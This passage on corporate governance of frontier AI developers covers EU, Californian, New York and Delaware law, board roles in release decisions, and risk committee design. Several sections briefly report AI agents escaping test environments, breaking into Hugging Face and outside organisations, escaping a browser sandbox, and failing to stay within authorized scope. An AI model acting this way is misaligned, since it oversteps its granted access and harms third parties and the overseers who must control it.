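In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter, which contains the duties of boards, probably doesn't concern most of them. xAI had signed only that chapter. Meta was not on the list. Article 55 still applies to Meta's models if they carry systemic risk, but Meta would have to justify its governance without relying on the Code.

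### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's guide, explains how a case can escalate. The AI Office starts with a formal request for documents and information. If the reply is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model, require the company to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain about its provider.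 All these measures are directed at the provider, so they affect directors only through the company.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August according to the Mondaq guide, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, also notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which the chairs who led the drafting of the Code had asked for. Staff can use it to tell the regulator, for example, that their board never meets its head of safety.

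The first serious test concerns two sets of incidents from summer 2026. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how each company had since changed its risk assessments. It dates the replies to 24 November.

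On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Neither company had received a fine.

These models were being tested, so it is disputed whether the Act applied to them. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but argued that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in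 the Hugging Face case.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company never releases. It is weaker for one the company later sells in Europe, because Article 55 then requires the provider to have assessed the risks of its development as well. If the lawyers are right, EU law leaves much of the period before release to the company's own governance, with no regulator to compensate for a weak board during the months when staff know least about a new model.

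### American states and the rules companies write for themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must implement their framework as well as publish it, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The framework must describe the company's governance structures, among other things, and cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law therefore applies to part of the period before a model's release, whose coverage is disputed in Europe.

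SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the governance practices that ensure they carry out their own processes. Developers choose those practices, which need not involve the board. The statute's whistleblower rules do require large developers to regularly pass on to directors what staff have reported.

The law has force because a company must also comply with the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. Suppose Larkfield grows large enough for the law to apply. If its framework promises that a board committee will review every release, skipping a review is a violation. If it promises only "appropriate senior review", an informal review by the founders is enough. A company that promises more board oversight therefore takes on more legal risk, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

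Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that private parties can't sue to enforce most of the law, even if the attorney general doesn't act. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, and once they make an initial showing, the company has to prove that it didn't retaliate.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to designate senior compliance personnel. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced the required "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework" like California's, which must describe internal governance, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This change gives companies more freedom to decide who is responsible for safety. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January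 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order does not itself override those laws, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out. Overriding them would take further action by federal agencies or a court.

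### The oversight duty in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have shaped much of the law on directors. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders. Most companies use their charters to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law does not allow this for disloyalty.

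The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. The court concluded that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for reporting to the board. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed, in *Stone v. Ritter*, that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings ("red flags").

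Larkfield's directors would risk a claim that they had set up no system if they had no arrangement for hearing about safety. They would avoid that claim if they received a quarterly safety report, but they could still face a claim that they ignored warnings if three reports in a row warned of unvetted customers and they did nothing.

Three later cases show how courts apply the duty. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria and killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court found that regulatory compliance and inspections did not amount to board oversight, and let the case proceed. Food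 safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

In 2021 a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim to proceed against the directors of Boeing after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither case went to trial on the directors' liability.

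A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run the company. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, but they must report red flags upward. If Larkfield's head of safety is an officer, she could breach this duty by deliberately keeping bad test results from the board.

These claims rarely succeed. A law-firm article on Mondaq quotes the standard from Caremark, under which "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" shows the lack of good faith needed for liability. Shareholders must show that directors knew they were not doing their job, and incompetence isn't enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders usually have to persuade the court that the board can't fairly decide whether to bring it. They must do all this before they can question witnesses, often with little more than board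 minutes as evidence. Minutes that recorded no discussion of safety were a large part of the case against Blue Bell's directors.

Enforcement also depends on who owns the shares. Blue Bell was privately held, but it had shareholders outside the controlling family who were willing to sue. If Larkfield's founders and its venture fund own nearly all the shares, the shareholders who could sue are the ones who wanted the early release.

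### Whether catastrophic AI risk is "mission critical"

A shareholder's lawyer could extend these cases to a frontier AI company with the following argument:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks at board level.
2. Courts look hardest at risks that are mission critical, such as food safety at an ice cream maker, because one failure can destroy the business.
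3. A company that sells only frontier AI depends just as much on its models not causing a catastrophe. After an attack on hospitals, customers would leave, governments might halt sales, and victims would sue.
4. Legislators now regulate this risk, through the AI Act and SB 53 among others, so directors also have laws to monitor.
5. Directors who set up no way of hearing about catastrophic risk, or who ignore warnings about it, therefore breach their duty of loyalty.

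The argument about dependence is convincing for a company like Larkfield. It is weaker for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other businesses. However, Boeing also had several lines of business, and that did not protect its directors from the claim against them.

A more serious objection is that the duty has mostly concerned breaches of law. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is the directors' job and courts don't want to second-guess it with hindsight. The SolarWinds case is a closer parallel. Hackers inserted malicious code into the software company's product and reached many of its customers, and according to the complaint the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years beforehand. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business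 but dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke a law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

The new AI laws partly resolve this objection. Existing law already covers a board that knows its company is breaking SB 53 and does nothing. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Suppose Larkfield did all of that and still released a dangerous model because its framework set the threshold too high. It might have broken no law, and a court would probably treat the threshold as a business decision.

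The duty also protects the company rather than the public. In the earlier example, an attack would cost society ten times what Larkfield is worth. A successful suit against the directors could recover at most the company's loss, and the money would go to the company. Patients would have to sue Larkfield themselves, and it might be bankrupt by then. Before an attack there would be no loss, so shareholders would have little to claim, however reckless the board had been.

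Under Delaware law, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. This is a reason to write safety requirements into statutes, because the duty would then cover harms to outsiders that the statutes prohibit.

The argument is therefore strongest against a board that does nothing. A court might well allow a claim against directors of a frontier AI company who had no committee, no reports and no discussion of catastrophic risk, especially if the company had also broken its published framework. It is much less likely to second-guess directors who met, read the test results and made a bad decision. Directors are therefore under legal pressure to create a process and keep minutes, which they can do without getting better at judging a model.

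### What public benefit corporation status changes

Delaware also lets a business incorporate as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefits. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's for-profit arm adopted it in 2025.

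Public benefit corporation status changes what directors may consider. If Larkfield were an ordinary corporation, its directors could defend delaying the profitable early release by pointing to the company's reputation or long-term value. In a public benefit corporation, they could say that the delay protected hospital patients, and a shareholder who complained would have a much weaker case.

The balancing requirement does less to force directors to act. Directors owe no duty to people merely because the named benefit concerns them, so patients can't sue. Only shareholders can enforce the requirement, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors are also protected if they were informed, had no personal interest in the balancing decision and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment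 would approve. Directors who released the model early after an honest discussion would probably meet that test. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but outsiders can read the report only if the company chooses to publish it.

The duty of oversight still applies to public benefit corporations. A claim that safety is mission critical may be slightly easier to make against one whose charter is about safe AI, since the charter supports the point. Courts have had little occasion to consider this.

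### One silent year under each regime

Suppose Larkfield has grown to 900 employees and €700 million in annual sales, and its newest model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It is a Delaware corporation and has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Its framework assigns oversight to a board risk committee. In 2027, neither the committee nor the full board discusses the framework, but staff still test models, vet customers, update the framework and carry out the yearly assessment.

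Larkfield has probably kept the promise it made in Seoul, because Commitment VI requires continuous review of the governance framework and the staff reviewed it. Critics could say the review is worth little because the reviewers wrote the framework, but the company would lose only some goodwill.

Larkfield is in a weaker position under the EU Code. Its committee has not overseen the company's management of systemic risk, so Larkfield could hardly claim the presumption for Measure 8.1. It would have to show that somebody else with enough independence provided that oversight. If it couldn't, it would have failed to meet the Code, but the Commission would still need to decide whether it had also breached Article 55. If the tests and safeguards were sound, the most likely result is a request for records, followed by pressure to correct the problem. The maximum fine of €21 million, or 3% of sales,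 seems improbable for this failure alone.

In California and New York, the result depends on the framework's wording. If it only names the committee as responsible for oversight, Larkfield can argue that the committee remained available and did not have to meet. If it promises that the committee "reviews this framework every six months", the company has missed two publicly promised reviews. Either attorney general could seek a penalty, but might never learn of the missed reviews unless an employee told them.

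In Delaware, nothing happens at first because the company has lost nothing. Then, in January 2028, customers Larkfield never vetted use the model to attack hospitals, and the company loses $300 million in contracts and settlements. Shareholders inspect the minutes, find that the directors never discussed safety in 2027, and compare Larkfield to Blue Bell. The directors point to SolarWinds, where a committee also existed and the claim failed even though the board went longer without discussing the risk.

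The directors would probably win on that evidence alone. They could lose if the head of safety had written to the committee in March about 40 unvetted accounts and received no answer. The shareholders could then argue that the directors had a reporting system, received a warning through it and consciously ignored it.

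## Which risk decisions go to the board

Larkfield's directors could follow up every warning about unvetted customers and still never vote on whether to release a model. The Seoul commitments, the EU Code, the state laws and Delaware's duty of oversight leave each company to choose which decisions reach its board. Six of these decisions matter most for large-scale harm:

- adopting the safety framework, and later changing it;
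- setting the level of acceptable risk;
- releasing a model;
- accepting an exception, which means going ahead although the company hasn't met the conditions in its own framework;
- pausing a model's training;
- resuming it.

### Five roles for a board

A company can involve its directors in each decision in one of five ways.

| Board's role | What management owes the directors | If the directors do nothing |
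|---|---|---|
| Being informed | News of the decision, before or after it takes effect | Management goes ahead |
| Being consulted | A chance to give their views before management decides | Management goes ahead |
| Being able to reverse | Enough notice and information to overturn the decision | Management goes ahead |
| Having to approve | A proposal to accept or refuse | Nothing happens |
| Deciding | The options and the evidence, with the choice left open | Nothing happens |

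Most boards can already reverse management's decisions, since they can dismiss the chief executive. Writing this power into a safety framework adds little unless management must also notify the board and wait before acting. A reversal can also come too late, for instance after people have downloaded the model's weights.

Directors vote both when they approve a release and when they decide on one. To approve a release, they accept or refuse the plan management has chosen. To decide, they compare the plans themselves and may pick one that management did not want. Companies tend to use "oversight" for any of the first four roles, so readers can learn little from the term about what directors can stop.

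### What the EU Code leaves open

The Code comes closest to regulating these decisions in Measure 4.2. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again before it proceeds, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code assigns these duties to "signatories", which are companies, and doesn't specify who inside the company must make the determination, so a chief executive could make it alone.

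Under Measure 4.1, on the level of acceptable risk, the company defines its own risk tiers, justifies them and adds a safety margin for such things as tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities. The Code requires the justification but, here too, doesn't say who must approve it.

Measure 7.2 concerns the Model Report, which a signatory prepares for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. The description has to cover whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced the decision, but it doesn't have to cover the board's role. If Larkfield's founders made the decision informally and without the board, an accurate account of that would satisfy the wording, though the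 AI Office would presumably have questions.

It still helps directors to read what would make the justification fail, because they then know when to reopen the matter. For example, if Larkfield accepts the risk because a filter blocks attack requests, the justification no longer holds once someone finds a way around the filter.

Each company's own procedures also determine when its framework counts as "confirmed". Larkfield has to write down how it will decide this for an updated framework, but it could require only the head of safety's signature. So Measure 4.2, Measure 7.2 and the definition of "confirmed" do not require a board to approve anything. A committee could provide the oversight that Commitment 8 requires by reviewing past release decisions every quarter.

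### OpenAI's written rules

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is unusually explicit about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or their designee, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

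The board's Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions" and require reports. The full board "may reverse a decision" where necessary, or order a different course of action.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers the company's duties under California law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach. The rules below come from both documents.

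| Decision | Written rule | Board's role |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the Preparedness Framework | The advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a designee decides | Can reverse |
| Changing the Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department runs the process and presents material updates to directors "for oversight" | Informed, perhaps consulted |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The chief executive or a designee decides | Can reverse |
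| Releasing a model | The chief executive or a designee decides | Can reverse |
| Lowering safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones | Three conditions apply, and no separate decision-maker | Can reverse |
| Pausing development at the highest risk level | "Halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards, with no separate decision-maker | Can reverse |
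| Resuming development | No separate rule | Can reverse |

OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly admits the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Whoever applies these conditions has to judge what the rival has done and how dangerous that is, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

The committee may have more power than the Preparedness Framework suggests. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described it as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework, published two months later, doesn't repeat this. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general attached to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 also let the committee halt a release. Even so, a power to delay is like a power to reverse a decision, in that the release goes ahead unless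 somebody uses it.

It is also unclear which directors "the Board" now means, because the Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring. The later document places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and makes the directors of an Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. The Irish directors could perhaps refuse to sell a model in Europe, but they probably could not stop a training run in the United States.

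Neither document states what probability of harm the company would tolerate. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident. Both describe acceptable risk only in phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable levels". This is normal for the industry. All twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company without a written tolerance still sets one each time somebody accepts a package of safeguards, but its directors have no document to review.

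### Four other companies

Companies often revise these rules, so each description here applies only to the version from the date given. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave its directors the largest role. Under its 2024 framework, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on the issues that reach it. A staff working group chooses those issues, so the directors may never see the hardest case.

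Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a model needed stronger safeguards, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to go ahead. They did not need the board's approval, but they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust first. Version 3 replaced this text in February 2026 and may not contain both clauses.

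Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal bodies such as its safety councils, rather than Alphabet's board, decide how to respond to a dangerous capability. Meta's framework from the same month had a leadership team decide on releases.

Anthropic's old division of labor has some merit, because changes to a framework can do lasting damage unnoticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying it. A board vote on each change would at least require someone to explain it.

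### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the top level of its own framework for the first time. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI set out what followed in four public statements:

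- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a coming model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The largest planned run was still on hold.
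- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large run on 28 August.
- On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release.

In all four statements, "we" concluded, paused, restarted and released. None identifies the person or body that made any of these decisions, or mentions the board or its committee. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also attributes the Critical rating only to OpenAI. Under the written rules, the advisory group would have determined that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the chief executive or a designee would have decided on the release. That is the most likely account, but the statements don't confirm it. The committee may also have reviewed everything in private.

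The directors' role matters here because the framework left much undecided. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it gave detailed examples of safeguards only for the level below. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress.

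Someone at OpenAI had to decide within weeks, while the rules were being revised, how much protection was enough for a kind of model the company had never had before. OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the measures included alignment tests that a model had to pass before wider internal use. These may well have been good measures, but choosing them amounted to setting the level of acceptable risk. Of OpenAI's decisions that summer, this one had the strongest case for a board vote.

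It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and it formally applied the Critical label only on 1 September, when its safeguards were ready. A director with a duty to approve any resumption would have had to ask whether a partial pause met the framework's requirement to halt.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. It isn't clear who at OpenAI made the decision or whether directors took part. A board vote matters less here because a company that wrongly shelves a model can release it later.

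### The case for a vote on the riskiest releases

The argument for requiring board approval starts with harm that a company can't undo and that falls mostly on outsiders. Astra's capabilities show that such harm is no longer remote. During one evaluation it discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack, and it also escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

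The next premise is that executives tend to underestimate the risk, because they gain from the release and believe in what they have built. This is plausible, but the Astra case counts partly against it. OpenAI slowed its own research at what it called "great cost", and nothing in its statements suggests that directors forced it to. But the slowdown came just after the Hugging Face break-in had publicly embarrassed the company, and executives may be less careful when there has been no such incident.

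Another claim is that releasing a dangerous model too early is worse than releasing a safe one too late. If so, the release should wait when the directors are silent or divided. The claim holds for a delay of a few weeks to a model with a new and dangerous ability. It is weaker if defenders need the model, and OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It is weaker still if a rival has already released an equally capable model.

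A power to reverse a release decision doesn't meet this need, because the directors have to learn of the plan, meet and find a majority before the launch date. If any of these steps fails, the release goes ahead.

The last premise is that directors face less commercial pressure than executives. I would not rely on it for every board, because a director who is a venture investor may want the launch more than the chief executive does.

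Directors have a stronger duty at OpenAI. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. But that duty has little effect if the chief executive makes those decisions without a board vote.

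If all of these premises hold, the riskiest releases should need the board's consent. The argument depends most on the premises about errors and about directors' independence. People who reject the conclusion usually doubt one of those two premises or raise one of four practical objections.

The most common objection to sending risk decisions to the board is that boards are too slow. Under OpenAI's monitoring system, staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No board could work at that pace, but staff can have the power to pause while the board keeps the vote on resuming. Release decisions allow more time. OpenAI had 27 days between its first warning about Astra and the launch, which is enough to convene a committee.

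The votes would also be infrequent if they were required only when a model first reached a new risk level. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one "Critical" in September, so its directors would have voted on cyber risk about twice in seven months. Changes that only add safeguards should not need a vote.

A harder problem is that directors would have little information beyond management's summary of tests they can't repeat. They could at least get the two documents that OpenAI's advisory group gets, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The safeguards document should list the remaining risk and any notable limitations. Directors can understand some of the important facts without technical training. For example, OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although monitoring was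 one of the main safeguards. A former hospital director could ask why that was acceptable. Still, directors who vote for something they don't understand give it unearned credibility, and better documents only partly solve this.

Critics also worry that a vote would blur accountability, since a chief executive could use the board's approval to deflect blame after a disaster. Minutes can limit this by recording who proposed the release, on what evidence, and who voted for it. Accountability is also unclear under present arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies often don't specify who has the final decision or a veto, and the public record on Astra identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

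The remaining objection is that directors who vote on releases become managers and can no longer judge management. German company law forbids the supervisory board to manage the company but requires that certain kinds of transaction be subject to its consent. Lawmakers evidently thought that refusing a plan was different from drawing one up. The objection does apply to boards that make the decisions themselves or attach pages of technical conditions to every approval.

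On balance, there is a good case for a board vote on the first release at a new risk level, the resumption of training after a safety pause, any exception to the framework, and any change that weakens it. For ordinary releases, informing the directors is enough.

### One week before launch

Larkfield plans to open its next model to all customers. Its tests have put the model in the first tier for cyber-attack. A week before the launch, a new test suggests that the model has reached the second tier, which would limit access to vetted customers. Repeating the test properly would take 20 business days. The chief executive wants to launch to everybody on schedule, with a new filter to block attack requests. The head of safety wants to start with vetted customers.

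The chief executive's plan is an exception to the framework. As a Code signatory, Larkfield may not proceed until it has determined that the risk is acceptable. It is probably too late to rewrite the framework to permit the plan, because the Code's deadline for confirming a framework is two weeks before launch. Whether anyone outside management can insist on that determination before Monday depends on the board's role.

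If the chief executive only has to inform the board, he can send directors a memo and launch the model even if one of them objects. If the rule lets him report at the next quarterly meeting, directors may not learn about the launch until months later.

If he has to consult them, he hears the objection before he decides. The former hospital director explains that hospitals can take months to install a software fix, and the retired auditor asks for the repeat test. He might change his plan, or he might note their views and launch anyway, knowing that the note will look bad if something goes wrong.

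If the board can reverse his decision, the former hospital director calls a meeting for Friday. The investor is on a flight and misses the meeting. The two founders vote to allow the launch and the two outsiders vote to stop it. Larkfield's chair has no casting vote, so the motion to stop the launch fails, and the model goes out to everybody on Monday.

If the board has to approve the launch, the same four people cast the same votes on Friday. The motion fails two to two, so the launch does not go ahead. Over the weekend the chief executive comes back with the head of safety's plan. All four accept it, and Larkfield opens the model to vetted customers.

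If the board makes the decision, the directors ask for every option and spend Friday comparing them. They choose vetted customers too, and the retired auditor, who knows about controls, helps design the vetting. The checklist may be better than one the sales team would have written. But when the head of safety later finds 40 accounts that nobody vetted, the auditor will be reviewing the failure of a process she helped design.

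## Board risk and safety committees

A board risk committee, or safety committee, is a permanent group of directors that reports to the full board and oversees how the company manages its most serious risks. Large companies already have board committees for accounts, executive pay and the choice of new directors. Having a few directors follow risk all year can prepare a board for decisions like the Larkfield launch, when the directors who voted had one Friday to understand a test that specialists would need 20 business days to repeat.

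Several other bodies have similar names. Suppose Larkfield's testers find that the filter against attack requests works in English but misses one in five such requests in Portuguese.

- A management safety group, which consists of executives and senior staff, would work out how to repair the filter. The chief executive can usually overrule it.
- An audit committee consists of directors and oversees the company's accounts, the controls behind them and the outside auditor. Unless its mandate went beyond finance, it might never hear about the filter.
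- An advisory ethics board consists mostly of outsiders. The company might ask it whether to launch in Brazil at all, and could ignore the answer.
- The board risk committee would ask why the company had tested only in English, who would repair the filter and by when, and whether the launch should wait. Its members are directors, so they can take the matter to the body that appoints and dismisses the chief executive.

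A body's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a board committee or a management group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a management group, while its Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. The quickest way to tell is to check whether every member is a director, because under Delaware law a board can delegate its own powers only to a committee made up of directors.

Some boards will prefer to give this work to their audit committee, which the EU Code also accepts. Its members already know how to question an auditor and follow up on a faulty control. But audit committees tend to have long agendas set by the financial calendar, and a model can reach a new risk tier in the week when the annual accounts are due. For a company whose main product is a frontier model, a separate committee is worth the extra meetings. A company with only three outside directors would appoint the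 same people to both committees, so one committee with two separate agendas would work as well.

### What a charter must settle

The full board creates a committee by adopting a charter, a short document that sets out the committee's work and powers. The charter needs to cover seven subjects, and vague wording on any of them can make the provisions on the others useless.

| Subject | Wording that achieves little | Wording that directors can use |
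|---|---|---|
| Mandate | "Oversees responsible AI" | Oversees the safety framework, the first release at each new risk tier, use of models inside the company, protection of the weights, and serious incidents |
| Members | "Directors chosen by the chair" | Three directors, none of them an executive, whom only the full board can appoint or remove |
| Powers | "May make recommendations" | May order further tests and hold a release until the full board has voted |
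| Access | "Receives information from management" | May question any employee without a manager present and see any document, including raw test results |
| Budget | "Reasonable expenses, subject to approval" | A yearly sum that the committee spends on advisers and tests as it sees fit |
| Meetings | "As needed" | Every quarter, and within three days of a serious incident or a test that puts a model in a new tier |
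| Reports | "Updates the board periodically" | A written report after each meeting, including dissent and any request that management refused |

The committee's mandate should cover more than releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation. A committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to ask beforehand how well the company isolated its test environments.

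A committee that can hold a release has more power than one that only reviews decisions, but it does not make the final decision. If Larkfield's committee held a launch, all five directors would have to vote on it. The founders could still win if the investor sided with them, but the company would have a record of who voted to go ahead and what they had read. A committee that can only recommend cannot force this vote, because management can launch before the next board meeting.

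A committee's access to staff and raw results matters most when something goes wrong. The head of safety may describe the Portuguese problem frankly to three directors but more cautiously if the head of research is in the room. Directors who can't interpret raw results still benefit from a right to see them, because they can hand them to an adviser. Advisers have to be paid, so if the committee must ask the chief executive to approve each expense, the chief executive in practice controls which adviser it can hire.

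Quarterly meetings roughly match the estimate, cited earlier, that major models appear every 110 days, but they leave gaps. If a test in early April puts a model in a new tier and the committee next meets in late June, the company may have used the model internally for eleven weeks by then. So the charter also needs to list events that trigger a meeting.

Delegating work to a committee doesn't relieve the other directors of their duty of oversight. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on a committee's report, so the committee has to give them one. At Larkfield, only the two founders would be outside the committee. Its members would already be a majority of the board, so they could win any vote if they agreed. The committee would give them time and the chance to talk without the founders.

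### What researchers have proposed

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, a 2023 study by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers a broader class of bodies than board committees. It divides the design into five questions: what the ethics board is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs. The responsibilities it considers include advising the directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management and acting as a contact for whistleblowers.

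A body that only interprets a company's ethical principles can manage with part-time members and no binding powers. One that also oversees releases needs to make quick decisions, see confidential information and have some way of making the company comply. An outside body has no power to compel the company by default, so the company would have to grant it by contract or through the company's constitution. A board committee has an advantage here because directors already have powers under company law.

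A badly designed ethics board can fail because of who is on it or because it cannot enforce its decisions. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later after employees objected to one of the members. In 2022 nine of the twelve members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the chief executive announced a plan for drones carrying Tasers. Most of the board had voted against a more limited plan weeks earlier, but the board had no means of enforcing its decision.

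For the other study, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and his co-authors sent a survey to 92 experts from academia, civil society and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do. The 51 who replied rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the companies should do. One statement was that the companies should have a board risk committee, which the survey described as a permanent committee within the board of directors that oversees risk management.

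On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, including the one about committees. The result shows that the idea had support among specialists three years before the White House took it up. It is weaker evidence that committees work, because the researchers chose whom to invite, 41 of the 92 did not answer, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that companies "should" have a committee. Since they agreed with so much of the list, the survey also can't show which measures they would have dropped if a company could afford only half of them. The statements that 98% agreed with included risk assessments before deployment, outside audits of models and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

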